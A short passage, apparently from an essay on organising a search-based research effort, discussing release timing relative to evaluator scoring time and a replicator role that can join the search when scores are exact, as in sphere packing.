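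Nobody has tested this combination, and the best release times will depend on the task. If the evaluator needs six hours to score a result, the team may have time for only one release. If scores are exact, as in sphere packing, the replicator has little to do and can join the search.
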